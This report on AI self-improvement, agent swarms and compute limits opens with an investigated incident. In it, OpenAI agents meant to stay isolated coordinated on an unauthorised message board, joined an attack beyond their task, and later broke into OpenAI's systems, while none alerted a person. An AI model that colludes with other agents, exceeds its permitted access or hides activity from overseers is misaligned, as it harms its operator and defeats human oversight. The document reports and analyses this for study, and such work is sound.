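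Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. Nobody ran the same tasks with 50 connected agents, or with 1,200 agents that couldn't communicate, so the incident can't show what the larger group added.

### How the investigators reached their conclusions

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They estimate that these cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The counts of agents and messages are the most reliable figures, because they come from the board and from transcripts that the investigators could match to it.

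The figures for assignments and motives are less certain. No person could read so much material in six days, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators worry that this made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

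OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents' later activity, including a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July, was outside the investigation's scope.

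### Reasons for alarm and for doubt

The incident is alarming because OpenAI had intended to keep these agents apart. One channel was enough for dozens of them to start working together within three hours, and later for hundreds to join an attack that many recognised as outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a person what was happening, but none did. Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents, although one vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the other agent obeyed.

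A larger population could make this more dangerous. Christiano expects billions of agents within about four years. If they could form groups as easily as these agents did, people might have only a few hours to notice a group and decide how to respond. This would matter even if agents became no more intelligent, because a group of existing agents can already do serious damage once it has a shared aim.

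There are also good reasons to doubt that the incident was the beginning of an explosion. OpenAI's test runs launched the agents, and participation rose when OpenAI launched more. Even if it launched only 20,000 in total, 94 per cent of them never appeared on the board. Most of the agents that did appear had impossible tasks, which gave them the same problem and plenty of time to work on it. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help.

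The coordination on 8 July also had precursors. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, and its researchers told the investigators that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May. Another board had opened about five hours before the main one and attracted far less activity. The agents already tended to look for other agents, and the launch of so many at once gave them an unusually good opportunity to find each other.

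The incident fits one part of Puelma Touzel's theory quite well. The same agents behaved very differently once they could exchange messages, so testing each agent alone would have missed much of what the group could do. But the incident doesn't show a threshold. Word of a useful discovery can spread quickly through a group without any phase transition, and nobody measured the agents' roles as communication improved. To test for a threshold, researchers would have to run the same tasks with communication channels of varying quality and see whether coordination rose smoothly or jumped.

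The end of the attack is just as hard to interpret. In Puelma Touzel's model, a population's roles survive the removal of individual agents, much as a magnet stays magnetic after losing some of its atoms. On 12 July, activity fell sharply when the main coordinators and many other agents stopped. This is only weak evidence against the model, because so many agents stopped at once. Some coordination survived, and by 13 July another agent was organising much of the remaining work.

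Some of what the group had learned also outlasted its members. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and began signing their messages in the same way. They could start with knowledge that the first agents had taken days to build, as people do when they inherit written records. But the knowledge was in the messages and the models' weights had not changed, so an agent that never read the board was no more capable than before the incident.

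## Whether agents can improve the agents they create

An agent that writes software could do more than leave notes for later agents. It could change three things about another agent, or about the next version of itself:

| What the agent changes | Time for one round | What researchers have shown so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scaffold | Seconds for a new prompt, hours to rewrite and test a scaffold | Large gains from a simple starting point, then smaller ones |
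| Code that trains or runs the model on its chips | Hours to days | From 1 per cent to many-fold, depending on how well people had already tuned the code |
| The model's weights, through new training | Three months or more for a large training run | AI does a growing share of the work under human direction |

Only new training changes the knowledge stored in the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also covers self-improvement in which AI systems revise their own outputs. This revision matters less here, because correcting one answer does not make a model better at the next.

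### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI agent. A new testing tool may help with one model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with trial. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and keeps an archive of its working descendants. Each round has five steps:

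1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents that score well and agents that have few working children, but any agent may be chosen.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming problems and proposes a new feature for its scaffold.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. This edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts ten problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest children then attempt another 140.
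5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping the weaker agents was useful. In one run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old. The models stayed fixed, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The agents learned to open part of a file instead of all of it, to replace single passages, and to try several solutions and have a model choose the best. A good programmer might have made the same changes, and the best agents roughly matched openly available scaffolds that people had designed.

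The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The system made two child agents at a time, so each took about eight hours on average to write and test.

The gains also carried over to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. A self-sustaining loop would need improvements that carry over to new models, because laboratories replace their models often.

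### Whether the editor itself gets better

A loop also needs agents that become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by having the original agent do the editing in every round. The children improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. When each parent edited its own code, progress continued for longer. Better editors therefore seem to have produced better children, which sustained progress but didn't accelerate it.

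The experiment also relied on the fact that editing a scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming probably gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not have the same effect. People had also designed the cycle of selection and testing, and the agents could not change it. Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that most self-improving agents depended on fixed loops of this kind, which limited how far they could adapt.

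*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that changed parts of the cycle. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a problem.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, went further by letting the editor rewrite itself. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that does the task and one that rewrites both parts. The editor began with very simple instructions, and the hyperagents added a log of which changes had raised scores and a memory for explanations and plans. One entry recorded that an agent judging research papers had started to accept 94 per cent of them, attributed this to an earlier overcorrection, and listed stricter rules for the next version.

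Hyperagents improved about as much on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. They did much better than the original Darwin Gödel Machine on tasks outside programming, such as predicting which papers a conference would accept. But when people adapted that system to those tasks by hand, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The most informative test used a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues compared the simple original with hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics. The table gives the typical accuracy of the best grader from each kind of run.

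| Starting point | Rounds | Could the editor change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hyperagent | 50 | No | 0% |
| Evolved hyperagent | 50 | No | 63% |
| Original hyperagent | 200 | Yes | 61% |
| Evolved hyperagent | 200 | Yes | 64% |

The evolved editor was clearly better at making graders. The researchers got 62 per cent when they transferred only the editor, compared with 10 per cent when they transferred only the part that did the task. Some of this gap comes from formatting, though. The original grader scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, so an editor that fixed the format would have raised the score a lot at once.

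Over 200 rounds, the evolved hyperagents' advantage nearly disappeared. Their experience on other tasks gave them a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the level they could eventually reach. After an initial jump, they plateaued, doing hardly better after 200 rounds than after 50. The plateau may reflect the limits of the underlying model, which no hyperagent could retrain. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

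### Faster code for the same chips

Agents can also improve the code that trains and runs models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a similar cycle of editing, testing and selection to other programs. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and an automatic test scores each version. AlphaEvolve took days to make an important operation in Gemini's own training 23 per cent faster, which would have taken engineers much longer.

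In this case a model did speed up the training of its successors, but it cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent. The operation it sped up must have accounted for only about a twentieth of that total, so Amdahl's law limited the gain here too.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why gains of this kind may come in spurts. If a piece of code already uses half of what a chip can do, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Other parts of training may have far more room for improvement, but agents may be worse at improving them. Suppose a training run has two stages of 50 days each, and agents can speed up only one of them. Making that stage ten times as fast cuts the run from 100 days to 55, but making it a thousand times as fast still leaves just over 50. Progress looks explosive for a while and then almost stops, unless the agents learn to improve the other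 stage.

The spurts are most likely where agents can check their work quickly. An agent can find out in minutes whether a new program runs faster, but it may need a long training run to find out whether a new model design is better.

Measured gains depend heavily on how efficient the starting code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives results for a task in which Claude speeds up code that trains an AI model. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. But code that an agent can make 52 times as fast must have been very far from its limit. A laboratory's own training code has already had years of attention, so it probably has less room for improvement.

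METR tried a harder starting point, the March 2026 record version from the NanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the record version. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, and that most of those hours go into ideas that fail. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would produce an improvement of about 4 per cent. AI agents have made only small contributions to the speedrun so far.

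Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises code to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches of an untouched tree, which is roughly what happens when Claude speeds up unoptimised code. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people had already found most of the easy improvements. A better robot can reach higher branches, so the comparison doesn't imply a permanent limit. But we can learn little about an agent's ability from the improvements it makes unless we also know how many easy ones were available.

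### How much of the research AI already does

To change a model's weights, an agent has to take part in the research that leads to the next training run. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand in 2021. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files.

Anthropic estimates in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends partly on how Claude judges Claude's work.

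AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by very much. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster. To double the pace, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The index is therefore consistent with Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which finds no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. It also fits METR's guess that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, because that acceleration could be well short of a doubling.

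Laboratories may also need AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. Naam reports Anthropic's view that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the present rate. If problems are getting harder, a laboratory could depend on AI more every month without progressing any faster.

Other measures also show use growing faster than results:

- Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart of what the median researcher spends on coding agents each day. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.
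- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. More lines do not necessarily mean better software.
- The same paper cites workers' own estimates of how much more productive AI makes them. These range from 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers to about 4 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

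People may misjudge their own productivity. A researcher who writes code four times as fast also still has to decide what to try and wait for the results, which may be why OpenAI's researchers ran so few extra experiments relative to the extra tokens they used.

To test whether agents can do a whole project, outside researchers Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have since released stronger models. The failure is still informative, because if agents can build and run experiments but can't yet turn them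 into findings that experts accept, people will remain a bottleneck however fast the code gets written.

Even if agents succeed in automating AI research, they might improve models much more at some tasks than at others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems doing research entirely inside a data centre would improve models against tests and could not tell whether the gains carried over to real work. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed's example is the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed thinks models will become good at running a company or designing a drone only through long and expensive use in the world, because for most such tasks nobody has recorded the data that a model would need to practise.

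This is a strong objection to the idea that general superintelligence would quickly follow automated AI research. It is weaker against an explosion confined to AI research, where the agents are already working on the real task. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for this possibility, which it calls a narrow acceleration, in which algorithms would improve faster and faster while abilities that matter to the wider economy lagged behind.

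### How strong the loop is now

All these measures bear on how much further improvement AI brings about after research makes it better. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a quantity of this kind a reproduction number, epidemiologists' term for the number of new infections each case causes. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The number could pass 1 before anyone saw progress accelerate, and progress could be very fast while the number was below 1, for example because a company kept buying chips.

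*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates the strength of the loop by multiplying three links.

The first link is from research to better algorithms. The paper assumes that training efficiency and research effort, which includes staff and computing power, have both tripled each year. If progress was steady, the returns to research effort (Chan and colleagues' r) are 1, so 1 per cent more effort makes training about 1 per cent more efficient in the long run.

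In the second link, better algorithms lead to more capable models. The paper measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Past results suggest that making training 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to the index, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

The third link, from more capable models back to research, is the hardest to measure. For a gain in capability to lead to another of the same size, each extra point has to make research about 15 per cent more productive (1 divided by 6.5). The paper estimates, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

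At 9 per cent, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency leads to another 0.6 per cent, then 0.3 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. The feedback more than doubles the original gain, but it cannot keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips. The paper finds that the effect of each point has been rising recently, so the loop could still pass the threshold.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms and research effort have grown, and estimates of this growth differ a lot. The paper cites one estimate that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting all kinds of algorithmic progress. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may now be growing faster than the paper assumes. The table shows how the threshold changes with these inputs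 when the second link stays the same. The fivefold figure is invented.

| Assumption about past progress | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| Efficiency and effort both tripled each year | 15% |
| Ratio of the exponents from Chan and colleagues' averages | 11% |
| Efficiency rose tenfold a year, effort threefold | 7% |
| Efficiency tripled each year, effort rose fivefold | 23% |

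Under the third assumption, the estimated 9 per cent would already be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. The calculation is therefore too sensitive to its assumptions to rule out such an acceleration, and its conclusion that the loop is currently too weak is best read as a central guess. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to publish more of the data that would narrow the range. The data listed in the paper include how fast algorithms improve inside the laboratories, how research budgets are divided between people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

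Naam is more pessimistic. He tentatively estimates that the software loop is five to ten times too weak, whereas the figure of 9 per cent falls short of the 15 per cent threshold by a factor of only about 1.7. He cites OpenAI's figures on tokens and experiments, the steep diminishing returns to training and thinking time, and signs that models need human help on shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested.

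Much of the disagreement could come from what counts as a gain in research. Suppose engineers say a rise in capability made them four times as productive, and this corresponds to a gain of 9 per cent a point. If the same rise increased the number of useful experiments by only 60 per cent, the gain would be about 3 per cent a point, which is within Naam's range and a fifth of what the loop needs. This is only an illustration, because the fourfold figure comes from Anthropic and the 60 per cent from OpenAI. The number of experiments is also a poor measure if AI helps researchers to choose better ones.

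Both estimates describe a period in which people still do much of the research, so neither measures how strong the loop would be after full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* simulates that later stage. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of research in other sectors. The simulation also includes the financial feedback loop, so its result doesn't show that software improvements on a fixed stock of chips would be enough to cause explosive growth.

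## What computing power and experiments allow inside one data centre

A new agent runs on chips that the data centre already has, so it either uses spare capacity or takes capacity from something else. The chips therefore limit how many agents can work at once.

### How many agents one cluster could run

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations over 100 days, then uses the whole cluster to run agents. The calculation has four steps:

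1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster delivers about 5.8 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. Suppose the agents' model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Each parameter needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so a token needs about 4 × 10^11.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives about 145 million tokens a second.
4. If each agent generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 2.9 million agents.

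This is an upper bound, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. In training, a chip can process many tokens of a text at once because the text already exists. An agent generates tokens one at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and the agent's stored context from memory, so they may spend much of their time waiting for data.

The cluster may also run out of memory before it runs out of processing capacity. Suppose it has 150,000 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and each agent's context takes up 10 gigabytes (again, invented figures). The chips could hold the contexts of at most 1.2 million agents, and fewer once the model itself is loaded. An agent waiting for a result needs no processing, and the scaffold can move its context to cheaper storage, so more agents could exist than could run at the same moment.

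Forecasts of the number of "researchers" in a data centre depend heavily on how forecasters convert tokens into people. The 2.9 million agents in the example cluster would generate 145 million tokens a second. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier forecast from Situational Awareness, assumes that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and expects perhaps 100 million human-researcher-equivalents by 2027. At 100 tokens a minute, the cluster's output would equal that of 87 million researchers. If a researcher's working day takes 500,000 tokens, as Chan and colleagues assume, it would equal that of 25 million.

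### A tree that fills the chips within minutes

Suppose the cluster is running only one agent, which starts ten others, each of which starts ten more, and so on. If an agent needs 2,000 tokens to write ten short briefs, each generation takes 40 seconds. After six generations, or four minutes, there are 1.1 million agents. The cluster has room for another 1.8 million, but a full seventh generation would add ten million.

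If the scaffold starts them all anyway and divides the chips equally, the agents slow down:

| Generation | Total agents | Tokens a second for each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 111,111 | 50 |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 50 |
| 7 | 11,111,111 | 13 |
| 8 | 111,111,111 | 1.3 |

From the seventh generation on, spawning more agents only divides the existing computing power among them. Spawning also becomes slower, because an agent running at 13 tokens a second needs two and a half minutes to write its ten briefs. A more sensible scaffold would make new agents wait in a queue, but the total output would be the same.

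The number of agents could therefore rise extremely fast, and the rise would stop just as abruptly. It would probably stop before the agents filled the cluster, because few operators leave a whole cluster idle and a swarm would normally have only the chips its operator had assigned to it.

### What could move the limit

Four changes could make room for more agents, and they take very different amounts of time:

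| Change | Rough time needed |
|---|---|
| Computing power taken from other jobs | Minutes to a week |
| Smaller specialised models | Minutes if they exist, weeks or months to train new ones |
| Cheaper inference (running a model) | Days for better code, months for a more efficient model |
| New chips | One to three years |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how easily chips can be reassigned. On 7 August, new security rules restricted work on the Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power that OpenAI assigned to training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers made those decisions, and a swarm of agents would need to be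 given the same authority over the chips or take it.

Switching to a smaller model can have a larger effect. A model with 20 billion active parameters needs a tenth as many operations per token, so the cluster could run up to 29 million copies. These copies would be less capable, though Cursor's swarms worked well with a cheaper model for routine work. The operator can use both models, but many copies of the smaller one may not replace one agent that chooses the right experiment.

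Agents could reduce the computing power that inference needs by writing faster code, but this is one of the tasks they are weaker at. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November update, estimates that the company's agents succeed without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but on only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for running models and serving them to users. A low success rate matters less if a test can quickly identify the useful attempts.

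New chips take the longest. Nesov expects most of the construction for an Nvidia system announced for 2027 to finish only in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*). Companies can also design chips for their own models, as OpenAI has done with Jalapeño. Friar describes this as a way to make hardware faster and more efficient (*The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, 2026). A better design can help only after the chips have been manufactured and installed.

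Each further generation of agents in the tree needs about ten times as much computing capacity. Spawning it takes 40 seconds, but if inference became twice as efficient every 4.5 months, the rate that Chan and colleagues assume for training, efficiency gains would take about 15 months to make room for it. Building more capacity has been similarly slow. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 1,000 times its level at the beginning of 2022, which means it grew tenfold about every year and a half on average.

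### Why experiments run short before thinking does

A research swarm can't use all its chips to run agents, because it also needs them to test the agents' ideas. In the example, the cluster delivers 5 × 10^24 operations a day. An experiment that needs a thousandth of the computation used in the original training run uses a tenth of that daily total. The cluster could therefore do ten such experiments a day if it ran no agents.

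If the operator gives half the chips to agents, 1.45 million agents can run at once, but together they can do only five of these experiments a day, or one for every 290,000 agents. The agents would produce ideas much faster than they could test them.

The imbalance arises because such experiments use far more computing power than planning does. One experiment uses as much as 1.25 trillion tokens of thought, or 2.5 million working days by Chan and colleagues' measure, and even a very thorough plan uses almost none by comparison. But an experiment a million times smaller uses only as much as 2.5 working days of thought, so a swarm could run a great many of them.

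How soon a swarm runs short of experiments therefore depends on how much it can learn from small ones. A short test is enough to show whether code runs faster, but a small experiment can make a new model design look worse than it is if the design, like the transformer, works best at large scale. Some experiments also have to wait for earlier results, however many chips are free.

OpenAI expects the bottleneck to shift in this way. It calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. The tasks that agents can't yet do will also take up more of the researchers' time.

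### The figures 124 and 1.6

Naam's best-known evidence for this bottleneck comes from OpenAI. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he compares a 124-fold rise in tokens per researcher with a rise of only 60 per cent in experiments. He treats both figures as measurements of OpenAI's research in 2026.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, a report on OpenAI's September post, independently supports the figure of 124. It gives a 124-fold rise since December in output for the typical research employee. The figure of 1.6 relies on Naam's account. The text of OpenAI's post gives no number for the rise in experiments, but it says that experiments per active experimenter increased through 2026 and in August reached their highest level since OpenAI's records began in January 2025.

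The two figures cover slightly different groups. One is for the typical member of the research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and the other is for people who actively run experiments. OpenAI notes that it also had many more chips than in 2025, so even the 60 per cent rise in experiments may not be due entirely to agents.

A 124-fold rise in tokens also exaggerates the growth in total labour, because researchers used few tokens at the start of the year but already did a full day's work. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have risen at most about fourfold. A 1.6-fold rise in experiments would then imply an exponent of at least a third, compared with 0.1 from the token figures.

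This is still a steep loss, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a person's. The figures also can't show whether agents led researchers to run better experiments or just more trivial ones.

Agent time has continued to rise, from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November update. The median researcher's daily use cost $2,400 in October at OpenAI's customer prices. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal capability index, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Epoch AI's public index shows 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices use different tests, but the gap between these rates is small compared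 with the elevenfold rise in agent time.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Researchers can often learn more from one well-designed experiment than from ten careless ones. Agents could choose experiments better, extract more from old results and find tests that need less computing power. If they do this well enough, research could go much faster on a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, most of their extra thinking will be wasted.

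Economists describe the trade-off with a formula. Let E be the computing power available for experiments and T the amount of thinking, each measured as a multiple of today's level. If the two have equal weight:

pace of research = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × T^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well thinking and experiments can replace each other. If ρ is negative, the scarcer of the two eventually sets a ceiling. If it is zero, the formula becomes the square root of E × T. If it is positive, thinking can replace experiments fairly easily. The table keeps E at today's level and increases only T.

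| Thinking multiplied by | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 times the pace | 3.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10 times | 32 times | 96 times |
| 1,000,000 | 24 times | 1,000 times | 42,000 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | No limit | No limit |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart in a laboratory that had ten times as much thinking, but they lead to very different outcomes with a million times as much. Historical data come from much smaller changes, so even a good estimate of ρ may be a poor guide to a data centre full of agents.

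Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses −0.2 to illustrate the sceptics' argument. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. That rules out infinite growth but still allows a dramatic speed-up, since a year's progress at today's pace would take about 12 days. Progress would then slow as the research became harder, unless the supply of chips also grew.

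*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a less favourable estimate. According to a summary posted with it, the paper sets ρ at zero but gives computing power two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. With those weights, past software progress was nearly proportional to the combined growth of the two. If the chips are fixed, only labour can grow, which cuts the returns to research effort by about two-thirds, to well below the level of 1 that a runaway needs. The same cut would reduce Chan and colleagues' central ratio of about 1.4 to less than 0.5.

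The operator in this model would also choose a smaller swarm. Research goes fastest when two-thirds of the chips run experiments and one-third run agents, enough for just under a million agents in the earlier example. Adding more agents would slow research, because the chips they used would contribute more if they ran experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) provides the best evidence against a computing bottleneck, using data on four leading AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, labour and computing power can replace each other well enough to avoid the bottleneck. But in a second model, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, research needs both, which suggests that the bottleneck would remain.

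The two models differ in which experiments they treat as important. Suppose better software halves the computing power needed to train an AI model of a given ability. The same chips can then run twice as many experiments at that level, so software progress partly relieves the shortage of computing power. But if researchers need to test ideas on AI models close to the size of the newest ones, each useful experiment needs more computing power as those models grow. The shortage then remains, even though experiments at earlier sizes need less computing power than they did before.

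Thinking more lets agents run fewer experiments only if they are good at choosing which ones to run. OpenAI's researchers currently think that people are better at this. In January, OpenAI's coding agents used most of their tokens for research and infrastructure code. High-level planning was still a minimal share in August, even as other uses grew. The specialists OpenAI interviewed for its November update said that most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. But one specialist in the first stage of training doubted that people would remain better at judging ideas for long.

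OpenAI asked 101 of its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its staff. If the two losses would slow research equally, and ρ is zero, computing power has about 59 per cent of the weight and staff 41 per cent. This is a very rough calculation from hypothetical choices, but it puts the weight on computing power between one half and the two-thirds used in the sceptical estimate.

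### What has driven Anthropic's recent progress

The argument over thought and computing power also affects how people read METR's report on Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes METR's finding that, by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI. Critics reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

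Noahpinion reports that METR's investigators were confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025. That doesn't rule out a larger contribution from chips used for experiments or from other spending. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs probably accounts for much of the speed-up but don't determine AI's share. Anthropic removed some of the most important evidence from METR's public report.

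### Measuring the trade-off directly

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The budget combines labour, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments. In METR's NanoGPT test, the horizons of the six models ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

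These results show how agents did with a given total budget, but not how they would have done with more thinking and fewer experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes that researchers assign computing budgets at random. For example, a laboratory could give some teams ten times as many agents, some ten times as much computing power for experiments, and some both. If extra agents helped much more when a team also had extra computing power, that would be evidence of a bottleneck. The laboratory would need to repeat the test with much larger swarms, because the three cases in the table differ by less than a third at ten times the thinking.

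## Whether a collective would act as one, and who would command it

Even if a data centre could run millions of useful agents, they would give their operator enormous power only if they worked towards the same ends and followed someone's directions. Otherwise they would be like the residents of a city, who pursue their own ends and don't answer to a single commander.

### When a group counts as one agent

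People often talk as if a company or a country wanted something. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this habit into a test. A group counts as one agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational steps towards a goal. The test has four steps:

1. Describe every member, what it wants and how it responds to the others.
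2. Describe the same situation with one agent and one goal in place of the group.
3. Change something in the first description, such as the rewards, and make the matching change in the second.
4. Compare the outcomes. If the two descriptions agree after every change of this kind, the group acts as one agent.

Sharing a goal is not enough to pass. In a small example from the paper, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive the same payoff:

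| | B chooses 0 | B chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents could get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither can gain by switching alone. Since the pair has two stable outcomes and the single agent has only one, the pair fails the test. The pair passes if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to it, because both then choose 1. Copies of one model might find this easier than unrelated agents would, since each could predict what the other was likely to do.

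Members can also disagree and still form one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose citizens, 1,000 in total, voted on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, their predictions had 89 per cent less error than assuming that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, their predictions were 9 per cent worse than that assumption. The simulation is very simple, but it suggests that a consistent way of settling disagreements can unite a group whose members want different things. In a swarm, an orchestrator or a voting rule might do this.

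A swarm could also be very capable without acting as one agent, just as a market can coordinate the work of millions of people without having a goal of its own.

### What unites and divides copies

If one copy of a model has learned to cooperate through training, all the other copies have too. Copies also have less reason than people to diverge, because they can communicate easily.

But two agents with identical weights can still have opposing goals. When a chess program plays against a copy of itself, each copy plays to win. Two copies of a language model could conflict in the same way if one were instructed to cut a hospital's costs and the other to protect its patients.

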